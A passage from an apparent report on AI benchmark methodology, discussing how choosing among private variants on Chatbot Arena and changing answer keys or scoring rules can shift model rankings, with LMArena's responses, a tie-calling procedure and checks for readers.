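The best-documented case of regrouping involves choosing a representative. Chatbot Arena, a voting website, lets developers test unreleased models under false names. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and worked out who had made the anonymous entries. They found 27 variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Including Arena's separate leaderboard for images raises Meta's total to 43.

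A developer could see its private scores and publish only the model it liked best. According to the later conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the provider with 27 variants published one model, which ranked second. That model also differed from the ordinary release. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from Arena that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the released version.

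Suppose six developers have equally good models, and one enters 27 variants while the other five enter one each. All 32 entries are equally likely to come first, so the developer with 27 variants has a 27/32, or 84%, chance of taking first place.

Singh and colleagues also estimated the effect in rating points. On Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes that choose a winner. In their simulation, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points above a single entry. (The summary of the same section gives 100 points for 10 variants, which doesn't fit this result and may be left over from an earlier version.) They then tested the effect on the real site, where two identical copies of one of their models received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine in between.

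The operators rejected most of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depended on a spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation did not use Arena's rating method, though the published paper now describes a simulation that does. LMArena also pointed out that the identical copies' intervals overlap, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for.

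The two sides' figures are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests. The identical copies had intervals of about 21 points to each side, so each rating had a standard error of about 11. Chance could easily produce a 17-point gap between them, as LMArena argued, but a developer that may keep the higher of two ratings benefits from such gaps. With that standard error, the highest-rated of 27 identical entries would score, on average, 22 points above its true rating. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 tests corresponds to a standard error of about five, which is plausible for entries with several times as many votes.

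A gain of 50 points requires variants whose true ratings differ. Suppose the true ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and chance adds a standard error of 11. The top-rated of 20 variants would then score about 51 points above the average, with 43 points from a real difference and eight from luck. Rating that variant again on new votes would remove only the eight points of luck.

The main disagreement is whether those 43 points belong in a ranking. LMArena thinks it is good if its votes help developers find their best model, and a customer who receives the winning variant does benefit. But a ranking that compares one company's best of 20 with another's only entry doesn't measure which company makes better models. The winning variant may also suit Arena's voters better than it suits anyone else, which was the complaint about Meta's entry. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since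 LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on it. The researchers disclose this and describe their own entries.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to cap the number of variants, for example at three. Arena has partly met these requests. Under the leaderboard policy of September 2025 (LMArena, 2025), a model tested before its release has a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026, version of 30 April) adds that once the test of a public model has begun, nobody can pause or end it. A developer that wants a rating at launch for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

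Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in late October 2026, keeps these rules. It still allows several private variants, sets no fixed number, and lets a developer withdraw an unreleased model during testing. New votes therefore remove the luck from the winner's score, but readers can't see how many other variants the winner beat.

The other complaint was about dropped systems. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had reduced 205 of 243 public models to almost no battles without telling their developers, while its official list of retired models had 47 names. Arena now keeps a public list of every model it retires from battles.

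### The same answers under a different key

In every case so far, somebody moved, chose or removed a system. An evaluator can also keep the systems as they are and change the scoring, which puts every result into a new comparison class.

In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) studied this in relation extraction, where a program reads a document and lists facts such as who works for which company. Some facts appear in a single sentence, and others can only be pieced together from several. Researchers often report the gap between a program's scores on the two kinds, and a small gap is supposed to show that the program reasons well across sentences. They kept two programs' answers on 498 documents fixed and marked them with both official versions of the answer key.

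| Answer key | Gap of the ATLOP-style program minus gap of P3M | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +3.1 points | 1.7 to 4.6 |
| Revised | −0.5 points | −1.9 to 0.9 |

P3M had a smaller gap than the ATLOP-style program under the original key but a larger one under the revised key, although both programs' answers stayed the same. The interval under the revised key includes zero, so the change is more accurately described as a clear difference becoming a tie than as a reversal. The 3.6-point shift is much larger than chance would explain.

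The original key omitted many true facts, and programs lost marks for finding them. The revised key adds 10,887 facts for these documents, about 71% of which span several sentences. Programs that had found more of the missing facts regained more marks, and the effect on the gap varied by program.

Lu and colleagues used retrained copies of the published programs because the released versions scored 3.6 to 10 points below their published results. Their study is therefore better evidence about how comparisons behave than about which published program performs best. They found 13 reversals in 57 checks. Ten of these are closer to a single finding, because they all came from the choice between applying a common confidence cut-off to all programs and letting each use its own.

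The audit also includes a simple test for whether a ranking is safe. Suppose A leads B under one key, and switching to another moves A's score by a and B's by b. The order cannot reverse if

lead > |a| + |b|

A lead of five points survives any switch that moves each score by two. A lead of one point may not.

### Calling a tie when the choices disagree

For less secure leads, Lu and colleagues propose that the evaluator list all the permitted choices in advance, such as three scoring methods. She marks the frozen answers under each, puts the results on a common scale and averages them. Then she resamples the test items to get an interval for the difference between each pair of systems, and calls the pair tied if the interval includes zero. When the permitted choices disagree about a pair, the averaged difference is usually close to zero, so the pair is tied.

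The procedure was tested on 2019 translation systems with three automatic scoring methods. The choice of method reversed the ranking of 11 of the 120 pairs among 16 German–English systems, and 3 of the 105 pairs among 15 Chinese–English systems. The procedure classed all 14 as ties.

The drawback of this approach is that many of the ties it declares are between systems that at least one scoring method could separate by itself. These made up 37 of the 56 declared ties (66.1%) for German–English and 22 of 25 (88.0%) for Chinese–English. Lu and colleagues call them false ties, although the method that separated a pair may have been wrong about it. Using just one scoring method would have produced similar rates of false ties, at 58.7% to 71% for German–English and 86% to 91% for Chinese–English.

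After its record of 14 out of 14, the procedure caught 73% of 180 reversals on later translation data. A stricter rule, which declares a tie if any of the disagreeing methods does, caught 89%, but between 72% and 91% of its ties were false. On relation extraction, where the problem first appeared, the averaging procedure caught only three of the 13 reversals. Lu and colleagues provisionally suggest using it where fewer than about a tenth of pairs reverse. They designed the procedure after freezing their plan on 3 October 2026, so the 73% is a better guide to its performance than the 14 out of 14.

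Averaging also works poorly when one choice is better than the other. The revised key corrects known mistakes in the original, but an average still gives the original key's results half the weight. An evaluator who knows that one key corrects the other should use the corrected key for every system and report the old result beside the new one.

### Corrections and excuses

Some changes are justified even after the results are seen. If a host cut answers off at 32,768 tokens when the plan required it to allow longer ones, the scores from that host do not measure the system specified in the plan. An engineer who finds the cutoff in the request logs, without having seen any scores, can justify a change whichever system it helps.

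It is harder to judge a fault that was found because a score looked low. The fault may be real, but nobody looked as hard for faults in the systems that did well. In the example of six equal systems, the lowest-scoring system has an expected score of about 67.1%. Any long log contains some oddity, and if the evaluator uses one as a reason to rerun that system, its expected score rises to 70%, a gain of 2.9 points even though she repaired nothing. Rerunning the top system for the same kind of reason would have lowered its expected score from 72.9% to 70%.

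Stenstrom and colleagues guard against this by hiding the marks from whoever decides whether to accept or repeat a failed response. None of the 18 other benchmarks they reviewed specifies such a rule. They also kept the row for Qwen3.6-27B, flagging that it fails their own definition of an identified system because they could not name its host. However, they rejected two earlier routes for that model after scoring, so hiding the marks did not protect that decision.

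Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* is a useful collection of real changes to judge, because every entry has a date.

| Date in 2026 | Change | For and against |
|---|---|---|
| 12 July | Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards now count only votes from 1 July onwards | Affects one model, and the entry gives no reason |
| 4 August | Two image systems' scores now come from their native endpoints instead of an outside host | States the new route, but not the old and new scores |
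| 30 September | The steerability score now covers every turn that Arena can judge, not just turns after a user's correction | Applies to all models and explains why, but not blind |
| 12 October | A score for recovering from command-line errors becomes a score for how rarely they happen | Applies to all models, with a new name and a promise of recalculated past scores; many models moved |

Arena had a good reason for the change of 30 September, since the old score gave models no credit for getting things right the first time. But the decision was not made blind. Arena also explained that the newest frontier models need fewer corrections and that the old score did not reflect this advantage, so the people who changed the measure knew roughly which models would gain. Nothing suggests that they wanted a particular winner, and the new measure may well be better, but a cautious reader would still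 treat the first ranking under it as exploratory.

The October change goes further, because recovering from errors and avoiding them are different abilities. Renaming the score was right because it helps readers avoid comparing the new figures with the old ones. ARC Prize likewise labeled its two harness conditions separately.

### How to make a change after the scores exist

An evaluator who thinks that her grouping is wrong can take these steps:

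1. She starts a deviation record for the proposed change and adds the names of everyone who has seen any scores.
2. A colleague replaces the systems' names with codes and removes all marks from the records. Someone who hasn't seen the scores then decides, using only the returned model names, request limits, error messages and reasons for stopping.
3. That person writes the decision as a rule that names no system, such as "exclude any route that stops before 40,000 tokens".
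4. The evaluator applies the rule to every system, including the leaders.
5. She publishes the registered grouping and the new one together, and identifies every system whose position changed.
6. She labels the new grouping exploratory and tests it on fresh tasks or later models, under a new registered plan.

Blinding is seldom perfect. An engineer may recognise a model from its error messages, and a log full of failed tool calls shows that the system did badly. If everyone suitable has already seen the scores, the evaluator can skip the second step, but she has to say so, and the remaining steps matter more.

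Publishing both groupings can be awkward when a fault made the original scores meaningless. If a host returned blank answers to half the tasks, the evaluator should still publish the old score, but mark it as faulty and leave it out of the main ranking. Readers can then see how much the correction changed the result.

The fresh test usually needs more data than the original. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true 3.2-point gap between two groups of three systems, she needs about 1,070 new questions per system, compared with the 400 in the original test. She should plan for more, because a gap chosen for its size is probably smaller than it looks.

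The kind of new data an evaluator needs to test a regrouping depends on her claim. Testing the same six systems on new questions can show whether one group of three is better than the other, but not whether open weights or a particular kind of harness made the difference, because the systems would keep the same labels. For a claim about a whole class, she needs systems that nobody had tested when she chose the grouping.

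### How a reader can spot regrouping

Most published comparisons have no registered list of pairs to check them against, so the reader has to rely on indirect signs.

| Sign | What to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A system appears in the cost table or the appendix but not in the ranking | Where it would have come | It failed an entry check that all systems took |
| A category has one or two members, or several conditions in its name | Whether the winner still leads without one of the conditions | The buyer really has those requirements |
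| An exception in a footnote applies to one system | Whether any other system meets the same description | Only that system had the fault |
| A developer's model is "max" in one table and "high" or "experimental" in another | Whether one variant has results in all the tables | The developer withdrew a variant |
| The introduction asks about models and the conclusion ranks products | Which conditions were the same for all systems | Careless wording |
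| A score changes although nobody reports a new test | The change log, or an archived copy of the page | A correction to the marking |

The most useful check for a reader is to put the missing system back, or move the boundary by one place, and see whether the headline result still holds. This takes a few minutes. In the opening example, returning hosted Birch to its class is enough to undo Alder's win. If the result holds under every reasonable regrouping, it matters much less whether the evaluator chose her grouping before or after seeing the results.

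A boundary that perfectly separates the high scores from the low ones is also a reason to suspect that the groups were chosen after the results were seen, but it isn't proof. With six equally good systems, a label chosen in advance that divides them into threes will separate the top three scores from the bottom three by chance one time in ten. If the label reflects a real difference in ability, it will do so more often. A reader can ask the evaluator for a document from before the results that uses the same categories, such as a funding proposal, a previous edition of the report or a dated email to the developers.
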